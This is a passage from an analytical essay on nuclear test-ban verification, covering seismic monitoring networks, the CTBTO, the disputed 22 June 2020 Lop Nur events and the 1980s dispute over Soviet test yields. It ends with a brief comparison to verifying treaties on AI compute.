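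Sweden proposed such a group, and the conference created it on 22 July 1976. The Group of Scientific Experts (GSE) had to specify a global network of seismic stations, the communications between them, the data centers that would process the results, and the cost. The network would use stations that countries already had or planned to build. Soviet experts missed the first session, in August 1976, but joined within about a year. By early 1984, 30 countries had sent experts.

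The group divided the data into two levels:

- **Level I** was a short list of measurements for each signal, such as when it arrived, its frequency and how large it was. An analyst at the station read these off the recording by eye and sent them by telex over the world's weather network. A station might report ten or more signals a day.
- **Level II** was mainly the recorded waveform itself. It took up vastly more space, so stations would send it only on request, for events that looked interesting.

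The division suited the telex lines of the 1970s, which carried about 80 bits per second. The levels also required different amounts of trust. Someone who receives only an arrival time has to trust the analyst who chose it, and a government hiding a test could leave a revealing signal off its list. With the waveform, experts in other countries can examine the signal themselves.

The GSE tested its ideas in three global trials, mostly using natural earthquakes. Earthquakes happen every day and no country is responsible for them, so Soviet and American scientists could practice together without either side having to admit or allege anything.

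In the first trial, in 1984, stations sent mainly Level I data over the weather network. In the second, in 1991, they also sent waveforms, using much faster links. The Soviet Union had proposed exchanging waveforms five years earlier. Up to four experimental data centers, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia, analyzed the results of the trials.

The third trial ran from January 1995 to February 2000 and used a single prototype center in Arlington. The plan included 58 primary and 93 auxiliary stations. More than 50 countries took part, and the center's reviewed bulletins eventually listed 99,212 events.

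The design changes suggest that the group had learned to stop relying on measurements that outsiders couldn't check and to use one center instead of several. Rival governments find it reassuring to have a center each, but separate centers may give different answers about the same event. A single center avoids this, provided that other countries can see how it works. Scientists from many countries therefore came to Arlington to help develop, run and evaluate the center.

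### What the group left to governments

The GSE's mandate did not cover how small an explosion a treaty needed to detect, or whether any country had broken a promise. In April 1958, by contrast, a panel under Bethe had told Eisenhower both that monitoring was feasible and that a ban's political advantages outweighed its small risks. The panel had no diplomats or political scientists, and opponents of a ban soon pointed out such weaknesses.

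This restraint probably helped the GSE survive the Cold War. According to its 1984 report to the Conference on Disarmament, the group wrote its reports by consensus, so asking it whether a network was good enough would have risked repeating the 1959 deadlock. Governments that had no intention of giving up testing could also take part, since a network design didn't commit them to anything.

But other factors could also explain the GSE's survival. It had long mandates, chose its own leaders, and received a great deal of work from scientific institutions in many countries. It also had far better data than the experts of 1959. No similar group with power to judge adequacy existed at the time, so we can't tell how much the narrow mandate helped.

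The narrow mandate also had a drawback. Because the GSE couldn't tell governments that the science was good enough, others had to, and in the United States much of that argument took place in Congress. The Columbia seismologist took part in at least five hearings, where he could speak only for himself, not for experts from 30 countries.

### Research as an excuse for delay

Khrushchev had some reason to be suspicious of technical talks. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s, seismologists could monitor tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963. But governments didn't agree on a complete ban until 1996. In the three decades after 1963, they carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week.

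The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space but allowed them underground. In return for supporting it, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted both better monitoring and an extensive program of underground testing, so better monitoring was part of a deal that kept the tests going. *The politics of verification*, a study of US–Soviet talks from 1982 to 1990 on two other testing treaties, likewise argues that technical arguments were misused to promote continued testing. But it also credits those talks with new verification procedures and changed attitudes about Soviet compliance.

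Richards and Zavales are judging with hindsight. Some of the evidence that monitoring worked came from tests that a ban in 1963 would have prevented. Officials at the time had good reason to want more data, and they changed their demands as the data improved. The United States had wanted 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory, but by early 1963 it was asking for 8 to 10. Khrushchev would accept only 2 or 3. More seismology might have narrowed that gap further, but it could not have resolved his other objection, that the West would use inspections for spying.

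The best answer to the worry about delay was a US proposal of February 1960. It would have immediately banned tests in the atmosphere, underwater, and underground above seismic magnitude 4.75, while the countries did joint research to lower the threshold. The Soviets accepted most of this in March, including the research, but they wanted a moratorium on smaller tests and offered no quota of inspections. Under such a treaty, research extends a rule already in force. The 1963 treaty also banned what governments thought they could monitor, but it didn't commit anyone to extending the ban as monitoring improved, and testing moved underground.

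The research was also useful when the politics changed. Negotiations on a complete ban began in January 1994 and produced a treaty in 1996. Ringdal and colleagues say the negotiators drew heavily on the GSE's work. Ringdal was the group's scientific secretary for all 20 years, so he isn't a neutral witness, but the negotiating mandate, which the Acronym Institute reproduces, also told delegates to take that work into account. The group's third trial was running during the negotiations. The end of the Cold War did more than seismology to make the treaty possible, but the negotiators could hardly have designed and tested a global network from scratch in under three years, and the opportunity might not have lasted much longer.

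### Preparing to verify rules on AI

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, makes a similar case for starting early with AI. Suppose several countries agree to stop training any large model whose ability to carry out cyberattacks reaches a certain level. Each will want to know that the others are complying, but none will want foreign inspectors copying its companies' models. Baker considers rules on training that uses very large numbers of specialized chips, and mechanisms built into those chips that could help inspectors check how people use them.

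He recommends research on chip inspection methods that are secure and affordable and don't reveal the owner's secrets. He also recommends building a limited verification system now, with enough legal authority for governments to close its gaps quickly once they want to. He points out that the strongest nuclear verification systems all followed weaker ones. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of long-range missiles. With these preparations, he argues, the main foreseeable problems of verifying AI treaties would be no harder than ones governments have already managed.

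Baker's claim is conditional. He leaves aside whether countries would agree on rules and focuses on training that needs huge numbers of chips. If developers learn to train dangerous models with far fewer chips, monitoring large data centers will catch less. In 2023, he also thought governments were likely to accept less costly verification for AI than for nuclear weapons, because AI security was a fairly low priority for them. Burnham's call for international safeguards suggests that this may be changing.

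Seismic waves cross borders, so American scientists could study Soviet tests from Norway without asking Moscow, but the methods Baker describes depend on access to the chips, so somebody has to let the inspectors in. Researchers could still practice on cases that wouldn't embarrass any government, as the GSE did with earthquakes. A few governments could each open one data center, run training jobs whose details they don't mind sharing, and test whether foreign inspectors can work out what the chips did. In some trials, they could hide a forbidden job among the permitted ones to measure how often the inspectors miss it.

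Such trials could still become an excuse for delay. Governments could guard against this by agreeing beforehand how many missed jobs and false alarms they would tolerate, and which rule they would adopt if the inspectors did better than that.

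## Running a monitoring network that reports data but not verdicts

Governments finished a treaty banning every nuclear explosion, however small, in 1996, while the GSE's third trial was still running. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna collects the data they would need to catch a violator. The organization doesn't legally exist because the treaty isn't in force. A Preparatory Commission of signatory countries does the work, with a provisional secretariat that has lasted nearly 30 years. The treaty can't enter into force until 44 named countries have ratified it, and nine ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

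### The network and its costs

The plan is for 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories, and CTBTO (2026) had certified 307 of these 337 facilities by mid-February.

| Technology | What it picks up | Stations planned | Share of data available from certified stations, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic, primary | Waves in the ground | 50 | 88% |
| Seismic, auxiliary | The same waves, to refine an event's location and size | 120 | 84% |
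| Hydroacoustic | Sound in the ocean | 11 | 85% |
| Infrasound | Very low-pitched sound in the air | 60 | 98% |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles and, at 40 stations, gases | 80 | 96% (particles), 87% (gases) |

Seismic, hydroacoustic and infrasound stations can show where and when something exploded. Scientists need radioactive debris to prove that the explosion was nuclear, but a well-sealed underground test may release none.

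The secretariat had 340 staff from 92 countries in July 2025 and a budget of $139 million for the year, according to CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025). The commission's budgets since 1997 have totaled about $3.1 billion. Only 18 percent of this was for installing and upgrading stations, so a similar network would likely cost far more to run than to build. The budget also excludes the upkeep of auxiliary seismic stations, which the host countries pay for.

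### From a tremor to a bulletin

At 10:38 Universal Time on 22 June 2020, the ground shook in Xinjiang, in western China. Nobody has accused anyone of causing this event, so it is a good example to follow through the system. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020, using waveform cross-correlation* (Kitov, 2026) describes both the event and the procedure.

The waves first reached the nearest stations. Many of these are arrays, which are groups of seismometers spread over several kilometers. Combining their recordings suppresses random noise, so an array of 16 instruments can pick up signals up to four times weaker than a single instrument can (the gain is the square root of the number of instruments). The stations send their recordings continuously over a closed network to the International Data Centre in Vienna.

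There, a computer compares the signal's average strength over a short window with its average over a longer one. If the ratio passes a set level, the computer logs a detection. Other software then searches for a single place and time that would explain the detections at several stations. It repeats the search as more data arrive, producing automatic event lists about 2, 6 and 12 hours after the event.

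Analysts start from the third list, correcting its entries and looking for events the software missed. About 60 percent of the events in their Reviewed Event Bulletin come from that list, and analysts find the rest by other methods, including searches from scratch. The target for issuing this bulletin is two days once the treaty is in force, but the center currently allows more time.

The 10:38 event appeared in the bulletin with 19 wave arrivals, a depth of zero and a magnitude of 3.87. The basic formula for this type of magnitude is:

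m_b = log₁₀(A/T) + Q(Δ, h)

A is how far the ground moved as the body wave passed, T is the wave's period in seconds, and Q corrects for the station's distance (Δ) and the event's depth (h). The US Geological Survey recorded what is almost certainly the same event at magnitude 4.1 and a depth of 10 kilometers. Competent agencies often differ by this much about small events.

The center then screens out events that are clearly natural. It uses the filters for depth and distance from land that seismologists developed after 1959, and it compares m_b with a second magnitude, M_s, calculated from the surface waves. An explosion's M_s is often about one unit below its m_b, so a relatively high M_s marks an event as an earthquake.

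Screening removes only the events the center can confidently explain, so those left over are unexplained rather than suspicious. They always include ordinary earthquakes and mine blasts, because the surface waves from small events are often too weak to measure.

### Who decides what an event was

The treaty's protocol leaves the final judgment about any event to the member states (Osugi 2026, *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*). The secretariat gives them all the same data and analysis. If it ruled on guilt, its 340 employees would be accusing a government that helps pay their salaries, and the accusation could lead to sanctions or worse.

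Some members are much better able to judge the data than others. Norway has NORSAR, whose seismologists have studied nuclear tests since the Cold War, while a small country may have nobody who can read a seismogram. The CTBTO offers free software and has trained more than 12,700 technical staff and station operators since 1999. About 2,000 people in 153 countries are authorized to use its data, but 34 signatories have no authorized users.

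The treaty also gives members three ways to investigate an event that the network can't explain:

- They can ask each other for clarification, directly or through the organization.
- They can give voluntary notice of large chemical explosions, such as mine blasts of 300 tonnes or more, so that nobody mistakes these for tests.
- They can request an on-site inspection.

A request for an inspection may rest on the network's data or on a country's own technical information. At least 30 of the 51 members of an executive council have to approve it, and the council has four days to decide. The inspectors can search up to 1,000 square kilometers, no more than 50 kilometers across, for 60 days, which can be extended by another 70. They may look for aftershocks, radioactive gas and signs of digging. The inspectors report facts, and the member states decide whether anyone broke the treaty.

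None of this is available until the treaty enters into force. In the meantime, the CTBTO keeps a roster of about 240 trainee inspectors and has held full-scale field exercises in Kazakhstan (2008) and Jordan (2014). It planned another in Sri Lanka for 2025, but Sri Lanka announced that February that it could no longer host, and the commission chose Namibia for 2026.

### North Korea's six tests

North Korea, which hasn't signed the treaty, tested nuclear weapons six times between 2006 and 2017, and the network detected every test. The first had a magnitude of 4.08, and the data center used 22 stations to locate it within an ellipse of 880 square kilometers, just small enough for a single inspection. The sixth had a magnitude of 6.07, and the data center used 189 stations to locate it within 109 square kilometers. The network had more stations by then, but the waves were also about 100 times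 as large, so the network's growth accounts for only part of the improvement.

Governments received the data in near real time and the reviewed bulletins on schedule. CTBTO's *The longest nuclear test-free period since 1945* (2026) reports that more than 100 facilities detected the 2017 test within hours.

These successes show that the network can quickly find a test the size of the 2006 one, which was small by historical standards. But North Korea announced all six tests, so no government had to persuade the others that they had happened. We therefore can't tell from these cases how well the division of labor works when the accused country denies testing.

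### The dispute over 22 June 2020

On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He said China had used "decoupling", a method of muffling an explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, which American physicists had described in 1959. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, says this was the first time the US had directly accused China of violating its obligations under the treaty.

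The CTBTO's head responded the same day in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (Floyd, 2026). He said the network had detected no event "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion" at that time, and that more detailed analyses hadn't changed this. He added that the network could detect explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 percent of the Hiroshima bomb's yield.

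Five days later, Li Song, China's ambassador in Vienna, cited Floyd in an interview published by the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). According to China Daily (2026), Li said Floyd's words "fully" demonstrated that the accusation was wrong. A foreign ministry spokesman accused the United States of inventing a pretext to resume its own tests, which President Trump had called for in October.

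On 17 February, Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state, said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at 9:18 Universal Time, 80 minutes before the uncontroversial one. The station is about 720 kilometers from China's test site at Lop Nur. Yeaw saw "very little possibility" that the event was anything but an explosion, according to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*.

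Floyd issued a second statement that day. He now said the network had detected "two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart", and gave coordinates for both. The events were far below the 500-tonne level, so nobody could confidently assess their cause from this data alone.

The two statements are hard to reconcile. If the cause of an event is unknown, it could have been a test, so Floyd couldn't rule one out. He described the reports he was answering as being about a test of hundreds of tonnes, so the first statement is defensible if he meant only that nothing looked like a test of that size. Osugi finds the change unexplained and wonders whether the Americans had been in contact with the secretariat.

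A more mundane possibility is that Floyd's staff checked only the data center's bulletin. It normally includes an event only if several stations recorded it, and the signal at 9:18 apparently came from one, so they would have found nothing for that morning. But Floyd's reference to more detailed analyses suggests that they did more than check the bulletin.

### What other analysts found

NORSAR also found the 9:18 signal. The signal's compressional waves, which push and pull the rock, were strong compared with its shear waves, which move the rock from side to side. Explosions often show this pattern, but so do some earthquakes, especially when only one good station has recorded them. Ben Dando, who heads NORSAR's verification work, told NPR that his institute couldn't "confirm or deny" a test. NORSAR estimated that an explosion would have been 3 to 15 tonnes if nothing had muffled it.

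Satellite images didn't help much. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez compared images of one tunnel area from March and June 2020 and saw no significant change. They warned that the site is large and that a careful tester would leave no visible signs.

Kitov reprocessed the network's recordings for 21 to 23 June with a more sensitive method, which looked for signals shaped like those of 76 known events in the region rather than for any rise in energy. The reviewed bulletin lists one event in the area for those three days, the one at 10:38, but his software found 30. Most occurred at places with a history of small events and at times that suggested mining or other industry. He didn't single out any of them as a possible test, and no analyst has reviewed them.

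Ford (2026), in *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications*, calls the accusation "highly credible". He argues that Washington must be relying on secret intelligence, since DiNanno and Yeaw also described preparations for larger tests, and no seismometer could detect preparations. His inference is reasonable, although Yeaw declined to tell NPR whether such intelligence existed. Ford has worked with DiNanno and Yeaw in government and wants the United States to conduct small tests itself.

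The most definite later account is *China’s Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), from the German research institute SWP. It describes two distinct explosions beneath the test site, with a signature that fits neither an earthquake nor a typical mine blast, and suggests that the second signal was the cavity collapsing after the explosion. This would explain the 12-second gap between the two signals, but a cavity collapses where the explosion was, and the coordinates Floyd gave for the signals are about 60 kilometers apart. Osugi also puts those coordinates well over 100 kilometers from the test site.

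With data from only one station, the error in those locations may be larger than either distance, so the coordinates don't disprove the idea, but they make it hard to say confidently that the event happened under the test site. SWP concedes that the evidence is inconclusive.

Seismologists had no such trouble with a larger event near Lop Nur, of magnitude 4.8. Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022), in *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake*, compared its waves with older recordings and found that they resembled those of past earthquakes more than those of past nuclear tests. Waves from an event of magnitude 2.75 are about 100 times smaller, and few stations can record them.

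### Whether the refusal protected the CTBTO

Floyd was right not to say what caused the two events, because nobody outside the US government, and perhaps nobody inside it, had enough data to know. The refusal also helped politically. Washington based its public case on a recording from the CTBTO's network, and Beijing based its defense on Floyd's first statement, so neither had much reason to attack the organization.

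The first statement seemed to clear China. Few readers would realize that an event can be too small to count as "consistent with" a nuclear test, so most would conclude that the network had recorded nothing. The Chinese ambassador treated the statement as proof of innocence, and Rodgers and Bermudez cited it as further confirmation that there was no sign of a test. If Floyd had published the times and coordinates of both events on 6 February, with the same warning that they were too small to identify, he would have stayed within his role and given China less to quote.

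Floyd had also promised too much before. On 30 October 2025, the day Trump called for new tests, he said that the network "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion anywhere on the planet" (Floyd, 2025, *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*). Less than four months later, he acknowledged at the Conference on Disarmament that the network could not determine the origin of everything it detected and "was never meant to stand alone" (Floyd, 2026, *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd*). The later description is accurate, and using it in October would have spared him some difficulty in February.

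The secretariat also sometimes makes its conclusions public. In April 2026, Floyd spoke to reporters, including one from the Kurdish outlet Rudaw, about rumors that two events in northern Iran in late 2024 had been secret nuclear tests. He said his staff had found the events "entirely consistent" with earthquakes and had said so publicly, and that governments were relieved. Such statements are useful to everyone, and they fit a system that screens out natural events. But if the secretariat makes one whenever it can clear a country, people will draw conclusions from its silence in other cases.

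NORSAR's response suggests a better way to withhold a verdict. Its scientists described the evidence that pointed toward an explosion and explained why it wasn't enough, so readers could see how uncertain they were. The CTBTO published two locations and a threshold. NORSAR can be candid more easily because it doesn't have to satisfy 187 member states, but the CTBTO could probably have published measurements of the waves without interpreting them.

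The more serious gap was that nobody could investigate further, and a power to issue verdicts wouldn't have filled it. If the treaty had been in force in 2020, the United States could have asked China for an explanation and then requested an inspection. Inspectors could have looked for argon-37, a radioactive gas that a nuclear explosion produces in the surrounding rock. Half of it decays every 35 days, so effectively none was left by the time DiNanno spoke, more than five and a half years later. The inspectors would also have struggled to choose a search area, since the two estimated locations are further apart than the 50 kilometers the treaty allows.

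### Missing data and restricted access

Until the treaty enters into force, the network also depends on countries choosing to send their data. In a 2020 report that Ford quotes, the US State Department accused China of "frequently blocking the flow of data" from monitoring stations on its territory. A country can't hide a large explosion this way, because stations elsewhere will record it. But a small one may register only at the nearest stations, so withholding their data does the most damage in the cases that are hardest to judge. Withholding data also looks suspicious, and the State Department listed it among its reasons for concern about Chinese testing.

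The CTBTO distributes its data mainly to government-authorized users. This probably makes countries more willing to host stations, but it also leaves outsiders with less evidence for checking claims. Rodgers and Bermudez searched several geological databases and found no seismic event at Lop Nur that day. For 11 days, outsiders had little information beyond Floyd's wording, which was misleading.

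Better analysis could help detect small events. Kitov reports that in earlier experiments, methods like his found 50 to 70 percent more events that met the data center's own criteria. Liang cites a 2020 report by two experts at a US weapons laboratory, who thought the network might be able to use recordings of past tests to detect new ones as small as a few tonnes at the same sites. The 500-tonne figure is therefore a cautious global one, and the detection limit may be lower at some sites.

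However, detecting more events doesn't make them easier to identify. If analysts have to explain 30 events instead of one over three days, nearly all of the additional events will be innocent, and any of them could lead to an accusation. Floyd told the diplomats in Geneva that governments could pay to improve the network and take voluntary steps before the treaty enters into force, but he has no power to make them do either.

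Meanwhile, the United States set off chemical explosives underground on 30 September 2026 to improve its own ability to detect low-yield nuclear explosions, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). If it keeps the results secret, its seismologists may become more certain about events like those of 22 June 2020, but other governments will still have to trust their conclusions.

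## Turning a measurement into a finding of compliance

A treaty that bans only nuclear explosions above a certain size requires governments to decide how big each explosion was, while a total ban only requires them to decide whether an event was a nuclear explosion. A modest error in estimating size can make a legal test look like a violation. For most of the 1980s, the United States accused the Soviet Union of violations, probably because of such an error.

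The accusation concerned the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the Hiroshima bomb. Stations around the world could record explosions that large, and nobody mistook them for earthquakes. Only the third step, estimating the yield, was disputed. *Seismic methods for verifying test ban treaties*, a conference paper from the time, calls it "remarkably contentious".

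### Choosing the limit

*The politics of verification* describes how the Nixon administration arrived at a limit of 150 kilotons. The head of the US arms control agency recommended 75. Nixon proposed 100 when he reached Moscow for the summit. Overnight, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger learned that Defense Secretary James Schlesinger insisted on at least 150, and Kissinger raised the American offer before the Soviets had answered.

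Officials thought foreign seismic stations could readily monitor any of these limits, so verification doesn't explain the choice. They more likely chose 150 kilotons because it interfered least with American weapons programs. The limit also removed a possible Soviet advantage, because very large explosions in Nevada caused damage in Las Vegas, while the Soviets could test on an Arctic island. The limit didn't take effect until 1976, so both countries had almost two years to test bigger warheads first.

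Weapons designers can't predict a yield exactly, so the two governments agreed to tolerate one or two slight, accidental breaches a year. People called this the "whoops" clause. It covered mistakes in predicting the yield of one's own bomb but not in measuring the yield of the other government's.

### From magnitude to yield

Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, or OTA, set out the method in a 1988 study. Analysts first average the magnitudes from many stations, then convert the result to a yield with this formula:

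M = A + B log Y + bias correction

M is the magnitude and Y is the yield in kilotons. Analysts work out the constants A and B from explosions of known yield, which for the Americans were mainly their own tests in Nevada. The bias correction allows for differences in how well the rock beneath each test site transmits seismic waves.

The US government classified its values for A and B. In *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, Evernden and Marsh (1987) published their own formula for larger explosions in Nevada. It can be rearranged as M = 3.96 + 0.8 log Y, so B is 0.8 and a 150-kiloton test in Nevada has a magnitude of about 5.7.

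The higher magnitudes at the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, come from differences in the upper mantle, the layer under the Earth's crust. Beneath Nevada, this layer is unusually hot, and hot rock absorbs much of the energy of the body waves that pass through it. The mantle under Kazakhstan is cooler and absorbs less. An analyst who applies the Nevada formula to a Soviet test will therefore overestimate its yield. If the difference between the sites is d magnitude units, her estimate will be too high by a factor of 10 to the power d/B.

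The Americans had seen this happen with a bomb of their own. In 1965, they exploded LONGSHOT, an 80-kiloton device, on an Alaskan island where the mantle is also cool. The Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons, 3.75 times the actual yield. With B at 0.8, this corresponds to a bias of about 0.46.

Seismologists could estimate the Soviet bias without knowing any Soviet yields, because surface waves largely bypass the hot rock. Evernden and Marsh compared body waves and surface waves from 33 Soviet explosions. The Nevada body-wave formula gave yields three to four times as large as the surface-wave formula did. Hot rock also slows body waves, and travel times at a station near the Kazakh site independently suggested a bias of about 0.45. OTA put the offset between the American and Soviet sites at 0.3 to 0.4.

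These differences look small on the magnitude scale, but they matter a great deal after conversion. The largest Soviet tests after 1978 had magnitudes of about 6.2, for which Evernden and Marsh's formula gives the following yields:

| Bias correction | Estimated yield |
|---|---|
| None | 631 kilotons |
| 0.2 | 355 kilotons |
| 0.35 | 230 kilotons |
| 0.45 | 173 kilotons |

### Random error at the limit

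Even with the right correction, estimates scatter around the true yield. American officials usually described the uncertainty as a "factor of two", which means that 95 percent of estimates for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Overestimates and underestimates are equally common, so a country that tests 20 times at exactly the 150-kiloton limit will appear to have exceeded it about 10 times.

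OTA reports that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had central estimates above 150 kilotons if analysts used a bias correction below 0.35. About as many American tests did by the same method.

Governments could instead call a test a violation only if a 150-kiloton test would produce an estimate at least as high no more than one time in ten. With a factor-of-two uncertainty and errors that follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, the cutoff is about 236 kilotons. OTA found that every Soviet estimate was within the range expected, at 90 percent confidence, from tests of 150 kilotons or less. Governments could therefore find about ten violations or none in the same recordings, depending on the rule.

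The drawback of the stricter rule is that a real 200-kiloton test would exceed the cutoff only about a third of the time. If better measurement reduces the uncertainty to a factor of 1.3, the cutoff falls to about 178 kilotons and roughly four in five 200-kiloton tests would exceed it. The risk of a false alarm also grows with repeated testing. A country that tests at the limit ten times has a 65 percent chance of triggering at least one, so governments need to decide what risk they will tolerate over a whole series of tests as well as for each test.

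Such a rule does not protect against a wrong bias correction. If the correct figure is 0.45 and analysts use 0.2, they will typically estimate a 150-kiloton test at 308 kilotons, and their estimate will exceed even the 236-kiloton cutoff about three times in four.

### The accusation

In 1976, the Air Force center that monitored foreign tests began reporting Soviet yields well above the limit. The Carter administration protested privately, and the Soviets denied the charge. A year later, the center's scientific panel unanimously agreed that the yield estimates needed a bias correction, but it recommended a correction only about half as large as the data suggested, to be fairly sure of never underestimating the yield of a Soviet test. Evernden and Marsh put the correction at 0.2 and say officials set it by "bureaucratic fiat" when the evidence already pointed to at least 0.40.

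In January 1984, President Reagan told Congress in a message reproduced by the Reagan Library (1984) that the Soviet Union was "likely to have violated" the limit. He expressed different degrees of certainty about different agreements, writing that the Soviets were violating some and had "almost certainly" or "probably" violated others. A December 1985 report, quoted in the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, likewise stated outright that the Soviets had violated several treaties but called a violation of this one only "likely".

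The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) made a fuller case. It regarded the 1977 correction as a political device for avoiding a confrontation, and any estimate of the bias as an educated guess. It then made an argument that didn't depend on the bias. Soviet yields at one site in Kazakhstan had roughly doubled after 1978, and the bias cancels out when comparing tests at the same site because their waves pass through the same rock. If the earlier tests were near the limit of 150 kilotons, the later ones must have been near 300. The later tests could have been legal only if the Soviets had spent almost three years testing at less than half the limit, which the foundation found incredible given the new missile warheads they were developing.

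Supporters of the charge also had evidence from outside seismology. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Alarming Soviet Developments* reported that at one test the Soviets parked their measurement vans about twice as far away as usual, and that the explosion opened unusually large cracks in the ground. Such signs suggest a big explosion, but they don't show whether it was 140 kilotons or 200.

The comparison over time is the best argument for a violation. The highest magnitudes rose from 5.8 to 6.2, which by Evernden and Marsh's formula means that the largest yields more than tripled. But this increase supports an accusation only if the Soviets were testing up to the limit in the first two years. OTA notes that Soviet testing in Kazakhstan had followed a similar pattern in the two years before the treaty, and that the Soviets may later have moved their larger tests there from the Arctic. Evernden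 and Marsh point out that all the large Soviet tests before 1976 took place in the Arctic.

The military argument is weaker. Both countries had tested large warheads before the limit took effect, and the director of Livermore, a US weapons laboratory, told Congress in 1987 that American analysts normally assumed the Soviets had obtained the data they needed from those tests. Evernden and Marsh also argued against the charge using intelligence estimates, which put the yields of new Soviet warheads at 300 to 600 kilotons. With a correction of 0.2, none of the Soviet tests before 1976 fell in that range, but five came out at 600 to 800 kilotons, where the Soviets had no known warhead. A correction of 0.35 to 0.4 put those five at 300 to 500 kilotons. This is a useful check, though it assumes that the Soviets tested the warheads at full yield.

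*Seismology, Schmeizology* (Lewis, 2007) recounts how Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, claimed "significant evidence" of violations, and how two seismologists, Ralph Alewine and Thomas Bache, argued that the seismic data supported the charge. Lynn Sykes of Columbia University and Ines Cifuentes replied in a scientific journal. Sykes and his colleagues later used body waves and a correction of 0.35 to calculate the yields of the six largest tests in Kazakhstan from 1976 to 1986, and got 140 to 176 kilotons, with an average of 153. The six highest readings are likely to include tests whose random errors were upward, so an average this close to the 150-kiloton limit fits compliance well.

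Evernden and Marsh's results support the defense less well. Even with a correction of 0.45, they calculated an average of about 175 kilotons for the five largest tests, and random error of 5 to 10 kilotons in that average can't explain the excess. They suspected the rock at the site or small errors in their formula. They used a larger correction than Sykes but got a higher answer, so the two groups must have used different magnitudes or constants, and the bias wasn't the only uncertain number. Evernden nevertheless wrote in *Lies that stopped a test ban* (1988) that the accusations "were known to be false when first made". His own figures justify only the weaker conclusion, which Livermore also reached, that the government had no good evidence of cheating.

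Officials often treated uncertainty as evidence of a violation. A Defense Department witness told Congress in 1987 that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons could have been as large as 300. Gregory van der Vink and Christopher Paine reply in *The politics of verification* that a 300-kiloton test has less than one chance in 40 of being estimated at 150 or below, and the same chance of being estimated above 600. A Soviet planner couldn't know which way the error would go. In June 1988, the head of the arms control agency told a House committee that the United States could not yet verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt, and gave this as the reason for calling violations "likely", although the same reasoning would count imprecise measurement against any country, whether or not it had complied.

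### Calibration at last

The treaty contained a remedy for the bias. Once both countries had ratified it, they would exchange geological data and the yields of two past tests for each distinct area of their test sites. Seismologists could then fit the formula to Soviet rock instead of guessing how it differed from Nevada's. But senators hesitated to ratify because they doubted that anyone could measure Soviet yields well enough, and without ratification the Soviets didn't have to supply the data that would have improved the measurements. The exchange didn't happen until 1988.

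The Heritage Foundation fairly objected to this remedy on the grounds that the Soviets could lie about the yields. The Reagan administration wanted to measure each large test directly with a method called CORRTEX. Engineers lower a cable down a hole about ten meters from the bomb and estimate the yield from how fast the spreading shock wave crushes the cable. Officials claimed an uncertainty of a factor of 1.3. OTA thought seismology could do equally well at a calibrated site. It suggested using methods like CORRTEX to check the yields of a few calibration explosions, so that foreign engineers would need to be on site only for those.

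Private scientists gained access to the Soviet Union first. In May 1986, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to install three temporary seismic stations around the Kazakh test site. The Soviets had suspended testing, so the stations couldn't immediately record a nuclear explosion. But they provided data on how seismic waves travel through the region and showed that the Soviet government would accept American instruments on its territory. When members of Congress proposed 12 official stations the following year, the White House refused, while still complaining that seismologists had no hard data from inside the Soviet Union. Paine had a stake in this dispute because he worked for the group that set up the private stations, but the refusal is hard to reconcile with the complaint.

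In the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other measure a nuclear test at close range. At the American test, the two CORRTEX cables reportedly gave yields of about 155 and 163 kilotons, both over the limit. The State Department said the test complied with the treaty. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismologists had measured 140 kilotons using the distant methods that the Americans called unreliable. The American readings were consistent with a legal test if the uncertainty was a factor of 1.3, but the United States was asking for an allowance that it had not made for the Soviets.

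The experiment also gave seismologists an independent measurement at the Soviet site. Lewis quotes a later paper in which Sykes and Göran Ekström concluded that the results supported their earlier estimates of Soviet yields and Soviet compliance. A Soviet journal then published the yields of many past tests. For four of them, magnitudes from a Norwegian station agreed with the published yields to within a factor of 1.3. Four tests are a small sample, and the US government refused to release more data, including the yield of the Soviet test in the joint experiment.

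The Bush administration dropped the word "likely" in February 1990, saying only that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously that September, after the two governments had negotiated new verification rules. The officials who made the charge never fully withdrew it, but the experiment had made it much harder to defend.

### What to settle before the first case

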